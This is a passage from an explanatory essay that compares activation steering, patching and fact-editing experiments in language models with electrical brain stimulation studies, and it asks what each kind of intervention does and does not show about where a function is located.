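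Shih and colleagues used one task and one layer in each of two models. In Qwen the task was turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, with the vector added at layer 7 and a multiplier of 15. In Llama it was translating English into Spanish, at layer 8 with a multiplier of 10. They picked these settings on separate prompts because steering worked well there, and then ran 64 new prompts per model under five kinds of intervention:

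- Repeated patching: replace the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and at every later layer.
- Single patching: make the same replacement at the chosen layer only, and let the later layers run normally.
- Steering: add the function vector once, at its usual strength.
- Natural-sized steering: add the function vector after shrinking it to the length of the natural change for that prompt.
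- Equal-norm controls: add some other direction, stretched to the length of the function vector.

For each prompt they measured how far an intervention raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong answer fixed in advance. Repeated patching served as the reference. Because it also replaces the activation after the last layer, it amounts to giving the model the benefit of the correct examples. It raised the margin by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. These are natural logarithms, so the odds of the right answer against the wrong one rose about 82-fold (e^4.41) and 14-fold (e^2.64). The other effects are fractions of the reference:

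| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated patching (reference) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single patching | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Equal norm: natural change for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Equal norm: average natural change from other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Equal norm: function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
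| Equal norm: random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Steering produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it used vectors much larger than the natural changes in activation. In Qwen, the function vector had a norm of 210.80, about 77 times that of the median natural change (2.74). In Llama, its norm was 20.22, about 26 times that of the median natural change (0.78). At natural size, the same vectors had almost no effect. Single patching, which puts the model's own activation for the task in place, produced less than 2% of the reference effect.

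Simple proportion would predict part of this. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, a vector 77 times shorter would have an effect of 0.544/77, or 0.007, which is what Qwen showed. In Llama the prediction is 0.824/26, or 0.032, and the measured effect was about half that. So the smaller vector's length explains its weak effect in Qwen, and the result gives no sign of a threshold beyond which the vector starts to do something new. In an ordinary run, however, the natural change is the only change at that site, and the patching result suggests that a change of that size there contributes little by itself.

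The equal-norm controls gave different results in the two models. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task clearly pushed the model towards the right answer. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, and only the random direction was clearly weaker. A researcher who tested Qwen only against random directions would have concluded that the vector was fairly specific to its task.

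Shih and colleagues also checked whether the model quickly converts the push into a lasting state of its own. They added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had built their own representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. By that depth, unrelated directions had also begun to affect the answer. The test is rather rough, because subtracting such a long vector is itself a huge push if the model has already altered or removed part of it.

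### How much the ratio depends on the chosen site

A single patch can fail even if the model represents the task. The patch replaces only the last token's activity, so later layers still read the shuffled examples from the earlier tokens. The task could also be spread over several tokens, or the model could work it out later. Shih and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and use "unnatural" only for the size of the push at the site they tested.

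The last possibility is more plausible because the attention heads that supplied the function vectors are all in later layers than the one where the researchers added the vector. In a normal run, their output cannot be present at layer 7 or 8, and activations for the correct and shuffled prompts may hardly differ there. The ratio of 77 partly reflects the choice of a layer where the natural change is small. At a later layer, the same vector might be only a few times longer than the natural change, which is worth measuring before anyone treats 77 or 26 as typical of steering.

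The contrast between the models is also hard to interpret because the model, task, layer and multiplier all changed together. These results therefore don't show that Llama in general responds more selectively than Qwen.

### Testing whether the model uses the edited value

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues changed an activation by a natural amount and got a large effect. They trained a version of Qwen to follow a sequence of moves through eight possible states and write down the state after each move. One part of the state is the same whatever order the moves come in, while the other part, a hidden bit that is 0 or 1, depends on the order. They used two sets of rules for updating the bit, named Q₈ and D₈ after the mathematical groups behind them.

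At the token where the model had just written the hidden bit, the researchers changed the layer 12 activation to match the opposite value, leaving the written text the same. They took the difference between the average activations for the two states and kept only the part along 16 directions in a 3,584-dimensional space. They used no multiplier, so the push was no larger than the natural difference between the averages.

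They then looked at the bit the model predicted after the next move. Suppose that the current bit is 1 and the edit changes it to 0:

| | Next move keeps the bit | Next move flips the bit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 | 0 |
| Model computes from the edited bit | 0 | 1 |
| Push merely favours the answer "0" | 0 | 0 |

A real change of state and a simple bias towards "0" produce the same answer when a move keeps the bit, but opposite answers when a move flips it. A changed answer on one kind of move is therefore weak evidence that the state changed. The right pattern of answers across different moves is stronger evidence, because it is hard to get unless later layers read the edited value and apply the rule to it.

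The model followed the edited state on 80% of items under the Q₈ rules and 91% under D₈, compared with about 2% after edits of the same kind in random directions. When the researchers kept the edited state but changed the next move, the prediction changed to match the new move. They also copied in an activation from another run whose next bit differed from the one the current move required. The model followed the current move on 80% of these items under Q₈ and 90% under D₈, so it was mostly not copying the other run's answer. The main results held in Mistral, a model from another family, where 93% and 94% of predictions followed the edited state.

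The setting is artificial. Shih and colleagues had trained the model to write the state down at a known place, which was an ideal site for an edit. The same edit had no useful effect on a version trained only on the final answers. Behaviours that people want to steer, such as honesty or politeness, also rarely have an exact rule for what should happen next. Still, the experiment gives researchers a standard to aim for, which is to test a supposed internal change in two situations where it should lead to different behaviour.

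It also shows that very different interventions can have similar success rates. On the Q₈ task, a function vector produced the desired next bit on 64% of new items, compared with 80% for the precise edit. But the vector was 2.19 times as long as the edit, and the cosine between them was only 0.25. At most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay within the 16 directions that held the state. Later layers may have converted some of the rest into the same change of state, but we can't tell from the success rate alone.

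### Finding the natural scale in a steering paper

The ratio to look for is

ratio = ‖αv‖ / median ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

where the double bars mean the norm, h₁ is the activation when the model shows the behaviour without steering, and h₀ is the activation on a matched prompt when it does not. All the activations must come from the same layer and the same kind of token position as the steering. A large ratio does not weaken the claim that the vector caused the effect. It does weaken the claim that the model normally produces the behaviour by changing in this way.

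If the vector is a plain difference of averages, the multiplier already gives a rough estimate of how large the push is compared with normal activity. For the wedding vector (2, −1, 2), α = 4 means a push four times as long as the average difference between the two kinds of text. The estimate is rough because averaging differences that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. The two differences behind the wedding vector, (2, −1, 1) and (2, −1, 3), have norms of 2.4 and 3.7, which average slightly more than the vector's 3. When the differences point in many directions, their average can be much shorter than a typical one, so a push at α = 4 may be closer in size to a natural change than the multiplier suggests.

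Many vectors have a different starting length. If the researchers first scaled the vector to a norm of 1, then α is the length of the push, and a reader needs to compare it with the natural change. For a function vector, multipliers of 15 and 10 corresponded to ratios of 77 and 26. In experiments that amplify one feature (a direction with a supposed meaning), the multiplier may instead apply to the feature's usual value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) mentions experiments that multiply such values by up to 15.

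Some papers give the strength of a push as a percentage of the activation's norm, which can make a large push look modest. Suppose an activation has a norm of 100 and the behaviour naturally changes it by 3. A push of 30 is 30% of the norm but ten times the natural change.

If the model's weights are public, a reader can measure the natural change by running a few dozen matched pairs of prompts and recording the activations. The same recordings show how far natural activations extend along the steering direction. A reader can find an activation's position by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers of v, adding the products and dividing by the norm of v. In the wedding example, the two wedding texts are at 1.7 and 4.3, and the two on other topics are at −0.7 and 0.7. The activation (4, 4, 2) starts at 2.7. Steering with α = 1 moves it to 5.7, a little past the furthest wedding text,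 and α = 4 moves it to 14.7, more than three times as far out as that text. A real comparison needs far more than four texts, but the calculation is the same.

A push of normal length can still produce an abnormal activation. Suppose two numbers in an activation always rise and fall together, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). If we patch only the first number of (3, 3) into (1, 1), we get (3, 1). Each number is normal on its own, but this combination never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations* found that a wide range of interventions, including patching, often take activations outside their natural distribution.

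Natural activations may also lie along a curve. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A straight push from one day towards the opposite side would pass through the middle of the circle, where there are no days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares such straight-line steering with a method that estimates the curve and moves the activation along it. The norm of a push doesn't show whether the activation followed the curve, so it is useful to plot the steered activations among natural ones as well as report the ratio.

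When a paper gives no norms and the model is not public, its strength curve may still help. If the vector is a plain difference of averages, the results near α = 1 should be read first, because a push of that strength is roughly the size of a natural change. If the behaviour appears there, the vector works at about that size. If it appears only at 10 or 20, the paper has shown that a large push can produce the behaviour, which could normally arise in quite a different way.

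## Separating the place that was stimulated from the place that does the work

Even stimulation or steering of normal strength can mislead a researcher about where the response is produced. The tissue that produces a patient's response may be centimetres from the electrode, and the layer that produces a model's response may come long after the edited one.

### How the effects of current spread

Experiments on monkeys in brain scanners show that the effects of stimulation largely follow existing connections. *Connectivity of the Primate Superior Colliculus Mapped by Concurrent Microstimulation* describes stimulation of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps aim the eyes. Activity rose at the electrode and in areas that anatomists already knew were connected to the colliculus, including an eye-movement area in the frontal lobe.

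Nikos Logothetis and colleagues found that stimulation can raise activity in one brain area and lower it in the next. In *The Effects of Electrical Microstimulation on Cortical Signal Propagation*, they stimulated the part of a monkey's thalamus that passes signals from the eyes to the primary visual cortex. Activity rose in the spots of the primary visual cortex that receive input from the stimulated site, but fell in the matching spots of the visual areas that come next. When they injected the primary visual cortex with drugs that block inhibition and stimulated again, activity rose in the later areas too. The long inhibition after each pulse had apparently kept the primary visual cortex from passing signals on. A patient's response to current might therefore come from increased activity in one area or from decreased activity in an area further along.

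The activity can spread past the first connection, though. In *fMRI Activity in the Macaque Cerebellum Evoked by Intracortical Microstimulation*, Matsui, Koyano and colleagues (2012) stimulated the touch area of the cortex and saw activity on the opposite side of the cerebellum. Signals from the touch area can get there only by passing through several cells in a row. Stronger current produced more activity in the cerebellum.

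*Medial temporal lobe functional connectivity predicts stimulation-induced theta power* (Solomon, Kragel and colleagues, 2018) tested in people whether a site's connections predict where the effects of stimulating it appear. The 26 patients had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The team first recorded without stimulation to find which electrodes had slow rhythms that kept in step. Then they stimulated in half-second bursts and measured a rhythm of 5 to 8 cycles per second before and after each burst. Connections clearly predicted the effect at 16 stimulated sites, 15 of which were in or near white matter, the bundles of axons that link distant regions. When the team stimulated these sites, the rhythm strengthened at the electrodes most closely coupled to the stimulated site and hardly changed at the least coupled ones, even after the team allowed for distance.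 Stimulating grey matter further from white matter had no reliable effect of this kind.

### Silent sites a few millimetres from responsive ones

Lyu and colleagues used connections between sites to explain why responsive and silent sites lay side by side among their 660 sites, although the strength of the current did not differ between them. In 28 of the patients, they sent single pulses through the electrodes, about 42 per site at two-second intervals, and recorded evoked potentials, the voltage changes that followed at the other electrodes. A strong, consistent evoked potential suggests that activity can travel from the stimulated site to the recorded one, and swapping the two sites tests the opposite direction. The team collected data on 301,505 pairs of stimulated and recorded sites.

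Sites where current caused a simple sensation or movement in one part of the body sent stronger signals than they received. The reverse was true of sites where current produced complex states, such as a feeling of floating in space.

Connections vary across the cingulate cortex whether or not a site responds to stimulation, so Lyu and colleagues also compared each responsive site with a silent one no more than 5 mm away in the same patient. The responsive sites had stronger connections with the posterior (back) insula. Connections with the anterior (front) insula and the side of the frontal lobe did not distinguish the two groups, and the silent neighbours of simple-sensation sites had anterior insula connections at least as strong as those of the responsive sites.

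The posterior insula is a plausible source of the feelings. When Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the insula directly, 67% of posterior sites produced a report, compared with 32% of anterior sites. The posterior reports were mostly of touch, pain or warmth. But the cingulate result is a difference in average connection strength, so Lyu and colleagues overstate it when they write that only the connected populations produced experiences. They also chose the insula for close study partly because it had already stood out when they compared simple and complex sites, and partly because many patients had electrodes there. Nobody blocked the posterior insula while stimulating the cingulate, and the recordings are consistent both with the cingulate contributing something of its own to the experience and with it just being a route to the insula.

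A site can also have a function even if stimulating it produces no response. A brief current at the front end of the insula hardly ever produced anything that patients could report, yet Parvizi and colleagues found that it was the most active part of the insula when people had to notice a rare target and hold back a mouse click. It also has strong connections with the prefrontal cortex.

### Speech arrest and Broca's area

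In the 1860s, the French physician Paul Broca examined the brains of two patients who had lost their speech and found damage in the lower part of the left frontal lobe. The region became known as Broca's area, and textbooks described it as the place that produces speech. That conclusion assumed that the damage Broca could see was what had caused the loss of speech. According to Alexandratou and colleagues, later scans of the brains showed that the damage was larger and extended further towards the middle of the brain than he had described.

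Stimulation can test much smaller patches of tissue. Tate and colleagues' *Probabilistic map of critical functional regions of the human cerebral cortex* (2014) combined results from 165 consecutive patients who named pictures and counted during tumour surgery. The sites where current stopped their speech were clustered in the ventral premotor cortex, which lies just behind Broca's area and helps prepare mouth movements.

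Alexandratou and colleagues found a similar result with 1,128 speech-arrest sites from six studies. The significant clusters were mostly in the precentral gyrus, the strip of cortex that includes the ventral premotor cortex. None were in Broca's area, although some individual arrest sites were in its rear part. The result is only partly independent because the pooled data include the 2014 patients. The analysis also used only sites that had an effect, so it can't show how often surgeons stimulated Broca's area without interrupting speech.

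The new location also rests on an assumption, that a place produces speech if disturbing it stops speech. A patient may fall silent because the current has disrupted the choice of words, the plan for saying them or the control of the tongue. *Timing and location of speech errors induced by direct cortical stimulation* measured how quickly speech stopped in 20 patients to try to distinguish these possibilities. Of 96 arrests that looked like a loss of motor control, 84 came from stimulating the sensorimotor cortex, most often about 0.47 seconds after the current began. But current in the supramarginal gyrus, further back in the brain, took about 0.46 seconds, so the delay alone does not show which process was disrupted.

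The review *Beyond Broca's and Wernicke's* describes a study of stroke survivors in which lasting speech problems depended on damage to the front of the arcuate fasciculus, a long bundle of fibres, whether or not the cortex of Broca's area was damaged. Speech problems that doctors had attributed to cortical damage may therefore have come from damage to the fibres underneath.

### The gaps in the motor homunculus

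Penfield's best-known map is the motor homunculus, a distorted human figure stretched along the motor cortex with its feet at the top of the brain and its face at the side. About half of the sites he stimulated there produced movement, mostly of the foot, hand or mouth. Drawing a continuous body through these points meant assuming that the tissue between them controlled the body parts in between, and that combining many patients would preserve each patient's layout.

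In *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023) found that three regions interrupt the map of the body in motor cortex. They scanned seven adults for hours each, long enough to map each brain separately. The foot, hand and mouth areas were connected mainly to their counterparts on the other side of the brain and to the neighbouring touch cortex. The regions between them were strongly connected to one another and to a network involved in planning actions. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they could also see the pattern in averages over thousands of people, but it was clearest in individuals.

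They then had two of the participants perform 25 different movements in the scanner. The foot and hand areas responded to movements of the foot and hand, respectively. The regions between them responded at least a little to most movements, and in another task they were more active while a participant planned a movement than while they carried it out. Gordon and colleagues propose that these regions prepare the whole body for action. The scans alone can't establish that, because they show which areas are active together, not what each contributes.

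Researchers historically did not record stimulations that failed to produce a movement, so their maps hid areas where stimulation had no visible effect. Gordon and colleagues found one such area when they reanalysed a large recent set of stimulations. Current there had never produced movement in any patient, and the area coincided with the middle one of their three regions. Penfield knew his drawing was rough and called it "a cartoon of representation", but its broad order has held up. *Object-oriented hand dexterity and grasping abilities*, a 2024 review, cites later stimulation work that confirmed an orderly progression of movements along the motor cortex.

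A researcher who reports only the layers where steering worked draws the same kind of map. The failed layers belong in the paper too.

### Why a surgeon can use a map whose theory is wrong

Hugues Duffau argues in the opening article of *Does Electrical Stimulation Map Brain Function?* (2022) that a surgeon removing a tumour needs to know where to stop, and that any disturbance of the patient's performance is enough to show this, whatever its mechanism. He regards a responsive site as an entrance to a large network, not as a self-contained centre. If cutting there would disrupt the same network as the current did, the surgeon should spare the site even if the function is performed mainly by tissue elsewhere.

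On this view, attributing speech arrest to the premotor cortex instead of Broca's area does not discredit the operations that surgeons performed under the old theory. Surgeons spared the sites where stimulation stopped their own patient from talking, regardless of where textbooks placed the speech area. Duffau also points out that fewer patients had lasting trouble with complex movements after surgeons began testing two-handed coordination during operations, and that testing the ability to understand other people's mental states reduced lasting problems with that ability.

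This protects only the functions the team tests. Duffau gives the example of a left-handed patient whose language depends on the right hemisphere. If the surgeon stimulates a certain fibre bundle on the left while the patient names pictures, the patient will probably make no errors of meaning, and the surgeon may cut the bundle. If the patient is matching pictures by meaning instead, the same current will probably cause mistakes.

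Someone who steers a model only to control its output can, like a surgeon, reasonably focus on whether the intervention works. If adding a vector at layer 20 reliably makes a model answer in Spanish, the engineer doesn't need to know which layers normally determine the language of its answers. A paper that claims layer 20 normally determines the language needs a different kind of evidence, because the steering result alone doesn't show this.

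### Tracing a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known warning in the model literature. It compared where a fact seemed to be stored in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, with where researchers could most easily overwrite it.

To find where the fact was stored, the researchers used causal tracing, a form of patching. The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 when prompted for the city the Space Needle is in. Adding random noise to the tokens of the name cut this to 0.001. The researchers then copied activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. For example, if copying one set of layers raised the probability to 0.4, the tracing effect for those layers would be (0.4 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 43%.

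ROME overwrites a fact by changing the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, these edits should work best where the tracing effect is large, but across 652 facts they did not. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

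These percentages need some care because nearly every edit succeeded at most layers, which left little variation there for tracing to predict. The average edit scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variance that the layer explained probably came from failures at the last layer. The ease of editing is still a strong result, because some of the facts traced to layers 16 to 20 and editing them at layer 6 worked anyway. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, the tracing effect did become related to editing success, but the layer still predicted success much better.

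An edit at layer 6 can change the model's answer without changing where the original answer is stored, because later layers read a running total of what earlier layers have added. By the time the model outputs a word, the new answer only has to outweigh whatever those later layers have added from elsewhere.

### Later work on locating and steering

Hase and colleagues changed weights, whereas steering changes activations, so their result doesn't automatically carry over. Some later evidence suggests that the places where a behaviour is easiest to read are also good places to steer. *REAL* (2025) scored attention heads by how well a small trained network could tell desired from undesired behaviour in their activations, then steered at the best-scoring heads. On a test of truthfulness, this worked better with half the data than an older method did with all of it. But the older method also chose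 its heads by reading their activations, so the comparison supports a better way of reading and doesn't show that the most readable place is the best place to steer.

*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared reading with pushing more directly. It tried to predict what an intervention would do from several kinds of evidence, including where a memory seemed to be located and how the model responded to a weak trial push. Most of the predictive power came from the trial push, even though it used none of the same strengths as the interventions being predicted, and location added little. Across three models, predictions for new items scored between 0.801 and 0.828 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

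The widest gap so far between locating a decision and steering it comes from mathematics. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied what determines whether five models write a plus or a minus sign. In each model, the sign was determined in identifiable late layers, along a single direction. Yet the same intervention at those layers worked 4% of the time in one model and 93% in another. The paper attributes the failures partly to redundant writers, several components supplying the same sign, and partly to rescue layers, which restore the sign after the intervention. Likewise, damage to one part of a brain can have little effect if another part can take over.

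The direction of a steering vector matters as much as where it is added. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) analysed steering with J, the table that links changes in an activation to changes in the output scores, introduced in the earlier discussion of equivalent vectors. J depends on everything the later layers do. A probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in activations, is trained without J, and the paper found that probes often pick directions with little effect on the output. Restricting probes to directions that later layers respond to improved the median steering result by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and made the probes only 3% less accurate at detecting concepts.

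### What a best layer can mean

Many steering papers try every layer and report the one that works best. That layer is not necessarily where the model represents the concept or makes the decision. A simple calculation shows how a best layer can appear even when no layer is special.

In a hypothetical ten-layer model, each layer after a steering push erases a fifth of what remains of the push. The effect on the output is proportional to how much of the push survives to the end and to the number of later layers that could use it.

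| Layer of the push | Later layers | Share of the push left at the end | Effect (product of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 1.6 |
| 7 | 3 | 51% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |

Steering works best in the middle layers only because a change made there lasts long enough and still has enough later layers to act on it. Real models are less regular, and the best layer may depend on the concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the effective layers differed greatly between concepts, so testing one fixed layer can make a usable vector look unreliable.

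*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a pattern much like the one in the table. In three models that handle sound and images as well as text, steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through the layers. The layer where a probe read the concept best varied far more, from 29% of the way through to the end. In one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, probes did best at layer 27 and steering at layer 20.

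That gap of seven layers may mean less than it appears to. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured how well probes separated concepts at ten depths in other models. From three-eighths of the way up, the score for any one model and concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers. When scores are this close, chance variation in the data can determine which layer scores highest. The best layer for reading is then close to arbitrary, so its distance from the best layer for steering shows very little.

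Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, provides more informative evidence by steering the language in which small models answer. In a Qwen model with 24 layers, pushing English prompts towards Chinese worked well at layers 17 to 23. At layer 18, 99.4% of the characters in the answers were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after a random push of the same length. Pushing from English towards Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, while pushing from Spanish towards English worked mainly at layers 12 to 17. If the best layers marked where the model chooses its language, that place would have to change with the language pair and the direction of steering.

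Srivastav also removed the language component from answers to Chinese prompts. Removing it in the early and middle layers changed nothing, and 89% of the characters were still Chinese. Removing it at layer 24, the last layer, cut the figure to 17.6%. One explanation is that later layers use the prompt to restore the language, and no layers come after layer 24.

However, part of the contrast with steering may come from how far each method moves the activation. Removing the component moves an activation to the midpoint between the two languages, a shift of about half the average distance between them. Steering from Chinese to English at layer 18 used a push of twice the average distance, roughly four times as large as the shift from removal. A fair comparison would steer with a push the same size as that shift.

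### Following the push through later layers

Researchers can check whether a steering vector's effect persists in later layers by running the model on the same text with and without the vector. At each later layer, they subtract the activations without the vector from those with it. The dot product of this difference and that layer's direction for the concept measures how much of the effect remains. Researchers need to find the direction separately for each layer because it may differ between layers.

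*Stories in Space* (2026) took such a measurement after steering at a single layer failed to change a model's behaviour. Probes on later layers detected the effect of steering at first, but it disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered at a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. They attribute the disappearance to the model's tendency to repair itself, but it is also possible that later layers hardly use the steering direction, which came from a probe. Under either explanation, the failure at one layer was not evidence that the layer lacked the concept.

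Patching shows where the model's own information arrives. The researcher patches the last token between matched prompts, one layer at a time, and looks for the layer where the effect begins to rise. Patching late layers nearly always has a large effect, because by then the activation contains the answer. If patching starts to work at layer 12 and steering peaks at layer 20, the information was already there eight layers before the steering peak. To find out which layer supplied it, the researcher should patch only what each layer adds, not the running total.

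The strongest test is to block a later layer's response to the steering. Suppose that steering at layer 14 raises the share of answers containing a joke from 5% to 65%. The researcher steers again, but replaces what layer 22 adds to the model's running total with what it added in the unsteered run. If the share falls to 20%, then 45 of the 60 extra percentage points depended on layer 22's response. Repeating this at other layers shows whether layer 22 is unusual or whether any such replacement weakens the effect. Resetting the whole running total would be uninformative, because it would remove the steering itself and the effect would disappear whatever layer 22 did.

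Physiologists have applied the same logic to a disputed part of the motor map. Surgeons sometimes produce movements by stimulating the touch cortex, and one explanation is that the activity spreads through short fibres to the adjacent motor cortex. Alexandratou and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers temporarily deactivated the motor cortex of macaques and then stimulated the touch cortex. The animals' hands still moved, so at least some of these movements don't depend on the motor cortex.

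If the effect in a model also survives a block, the blocked layer may not have contributed to it, or another layer may have taken over. The second explanation is a real possibility, given the redundant writers and rescue layers in the study of plus and minus signs. Blocking several layers together can help distinguish the two. If no single block matters but blocking layers 21, 22 and 23 at once removes the jokes, those layers were probably compensating for one another.

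## Testing whether the system needs what was stimulated

Blocking a layer during steering shows whether the steered behaviour depends on that layer, but not whether the model needs the layer when nobody is steering. The fourth of the five claims is that the model needs it even then, and stimulation alone can't settle that. Someone has to remove the layer without steering and see what the model can no longer do.

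A site can be responsive or silent, and the system may or may not need it. The human brain has examples of all four combinations:

| | Needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsive** | Primary visual cortex: current produces flashes of light, and damage leaves a blind area | Basal temporal language area: current can stop speech, but patients still talk after surgeons remove it |
| **Silent** | Frontal pole: current produces nothing that patients report, but damage nearby makes people worse at judging their own perceptions | Much of the tissue that surgeons remove around tumours after finding no naming errors there |

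Whether a system needs a piece of tissue depends on the task and on when it is tested. *Functional Outcome after Language Mapping for Glioma Resection* (Sanai, Mirzadeh and Berger, 2008) reports on 250 patients whose surgeons spared the language sites they found and removed tissue where stimulation had not disrupted language. A week after surgery, 56 patients had new or worse language problems, but six months later all but 4 of them had recovered. Swelling probably caused some of the early problems, but anyone who tested only in the first week would have concluded that language needed much more of the removed tissue than the later results suggest.

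### Tissue that responds but can be removed

The basal temporal language area is on the underside of the left temporal lobe. In *Basal temporal language area* (1991), Lüders and colleagues reported that strong current there could leave patients unable to speak or understand speech. Operations for temporal lobe epilepsy often remove this area and the patients can still talk, even though the surgeons' rule would class it as necessary for language. In *Cognitive effects of resecting basal temporal language areas* (1996), Krauss and colleagues looked for subtler losses. They found no general loss of language, but some patients became worse at naming things. The area is therefore not needed for conversation, but it may be needed for naming.

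A few seconds of current can impair language more than permanently removing the stimulated tissue. One reason is that current spreads, so the patient may fall silent because it has disrupted another area that language does need. The brain also has months to adjust after an operation, but only seconds during stimulation. Finally, current makes tissue send abnormal signals to areas that are still working, which may disrupt them more than receiving no signals from that tissue would.

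The brain can also compensate for damage before surgery. *Direct electrical stimulation mapping of cognitive functions in the human brain* (Mahon, Miozzo and Pilcher, 2019) describes how Herbet and colleagues stimulated the inferior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that runs along the temporal lobe. Stimulation caused naming errors only in patients without long-standing damage to the front of the left temporal lobe. In the others, naming had apparently moved to a different route. If stimulation caused no naming errors in one of those patients, we could infer little about what the bundle does in a healthy brain.

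### Evoking a response and disrupting a task

Stimulation can add an experience, such as seeing a flash, or interfere with something the patient is already doing, such as naming pictures. Mahon and colleagues describe the interference as a temporary lesion, though they note that stimulation sometimes improves performance instead. Belkhir and colleagues suggest that the improvement could occur when the current stops before the stimulated region starts its part of the task, leaving the region more excitable.

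A naming error that recurs during stimulation is good evidence that the current interfered with something the patient needed at that moment, but much weaker evidence about what it interfered with. To name a picture of a cat, a patient has to recognise the animal, find the word, assemble its sounds and move her mouth. If she says "dog", the current probably disturbed her choice of word, and if she says "chat", it probably disturbed her control of speech. But such informative errors occur in only about 1% to 3% of trials with current. The most common error is no answer, which could come from a failure at any step.

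A correct answer is weak evidence too. After allowing for the errors that patients would have made anyway, Belkhir and colleagues estimate that current caused an error in only about 6.9% of trials. But patients gave correct answers more slowly with current than without it, and they were slower still when the current was above 3.5 mA or the stimulated site was within 8.5 mm of a site where current had caused an error. So stimulating a site can seem to have no effect because the surgeon checks for mistakes but doesn't time the answers.

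Slower naming may not show that naming needs the stimulated site, because the current may have reached the nearby error site and caused the delay there. One result from the same patient favours this explanation. The strength of the fibre connection to an error site predicted the delay, and physical distance did not improve the prediction once the researchers had accounted for connection strength.

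The timing of the current provides better evidence that different sites contribute to different steps. Current slowed answers most when it began early relative to the picture in the back of the temporal lobe, which helps to find words, and when it began late in the speech areas of the sensorimotor cortex. In recordings from 11 other patients, areas that were vulnerable later also tended to become active later.

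Belkhir and colleagues also claim to have found bottlenecks, places where all naming has to pass through one process. If a site is a bottleneck, blocking it for another 100 milliseconds should delay the answer by 100 milliseconds. In the speech sensorimotor cortex and the front of the supramarginal gyrus, the delay was almost exactly that long, compared with 21 milliseconds at a site further back in the temporal lobe.

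This measurement has a serious problem. Surgeons often stop the current when the patient answers, so slow answers can cause long stimulation as well as result from it. The analysis also used only trials in which the patient began to answer while the current was still on, so the measured duration includes current that flowed after the answer began and can't have delayed it. The researchers reply that surgeons' habits wouldn't make the relationship differ between regions. That is a fair point but not decisive, since those habits may also differ between regions.

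A simpler result supports the bottleneck better. In the remaining 7% of correct trials, patients knew the word but couldn't begin to say it until the current stopped. These trials were concentrated in the speech sensorimotor cortex, where they made up as many as 35% of correct answers.

### Where silence is common

*Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Shi and colleagues, 2020) measured how often sites across the whole cortex respond to stimulation. The study covered 1,537 sites in 67 patients and grouped the sites into 17 networks, sets of areas whose activity rises and falls together when people rest in a scanner. A site counted as responsive if current changed the patient's experience or caused a movement that the patient noticed.

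Response rates were highest in the networks for vision and for touch and movement, at up to about 67%. They were lowest in networks that handle abstract or varied tasks, including the default network, which is active during mind-wandering, remembering and dreaming. Stimulating the very front of the prefrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobe ahead of the motor areas) produced no responses. In a separate study of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, stimulation produced responses at 17% of 172 sites, mostly smells, tastes and bodily sensations.

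These rates don't measure how much each area matters. The default network is active for much of the day, yet it rarely responds to stimulation. *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience* reports that the responses it does produce tend to be complex and varied, which fits a network with many uses. Neither excitability nor the amount of myelin, the insulation around axons, explained the rates, so the silent areas are not just harder to excite. Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, found that areas with strong two-way connections tended to respond more often, but they warn that this result is not statistically robust.

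### Does seeing need the prefrontal cortex?

Researchers cite the silent prefrontal sites as evidence in a dispute about consciousness, in the sense of having an experience. In global workspace theories, a perception becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex holds on to it and makes it available to the rest of the brain. In higher-order theories, it becomes conscious when the brain also represents the perception as its own, and many versions place that representation in the prefrontal cortex. In rival theories, activity within the sensory areas is enough.

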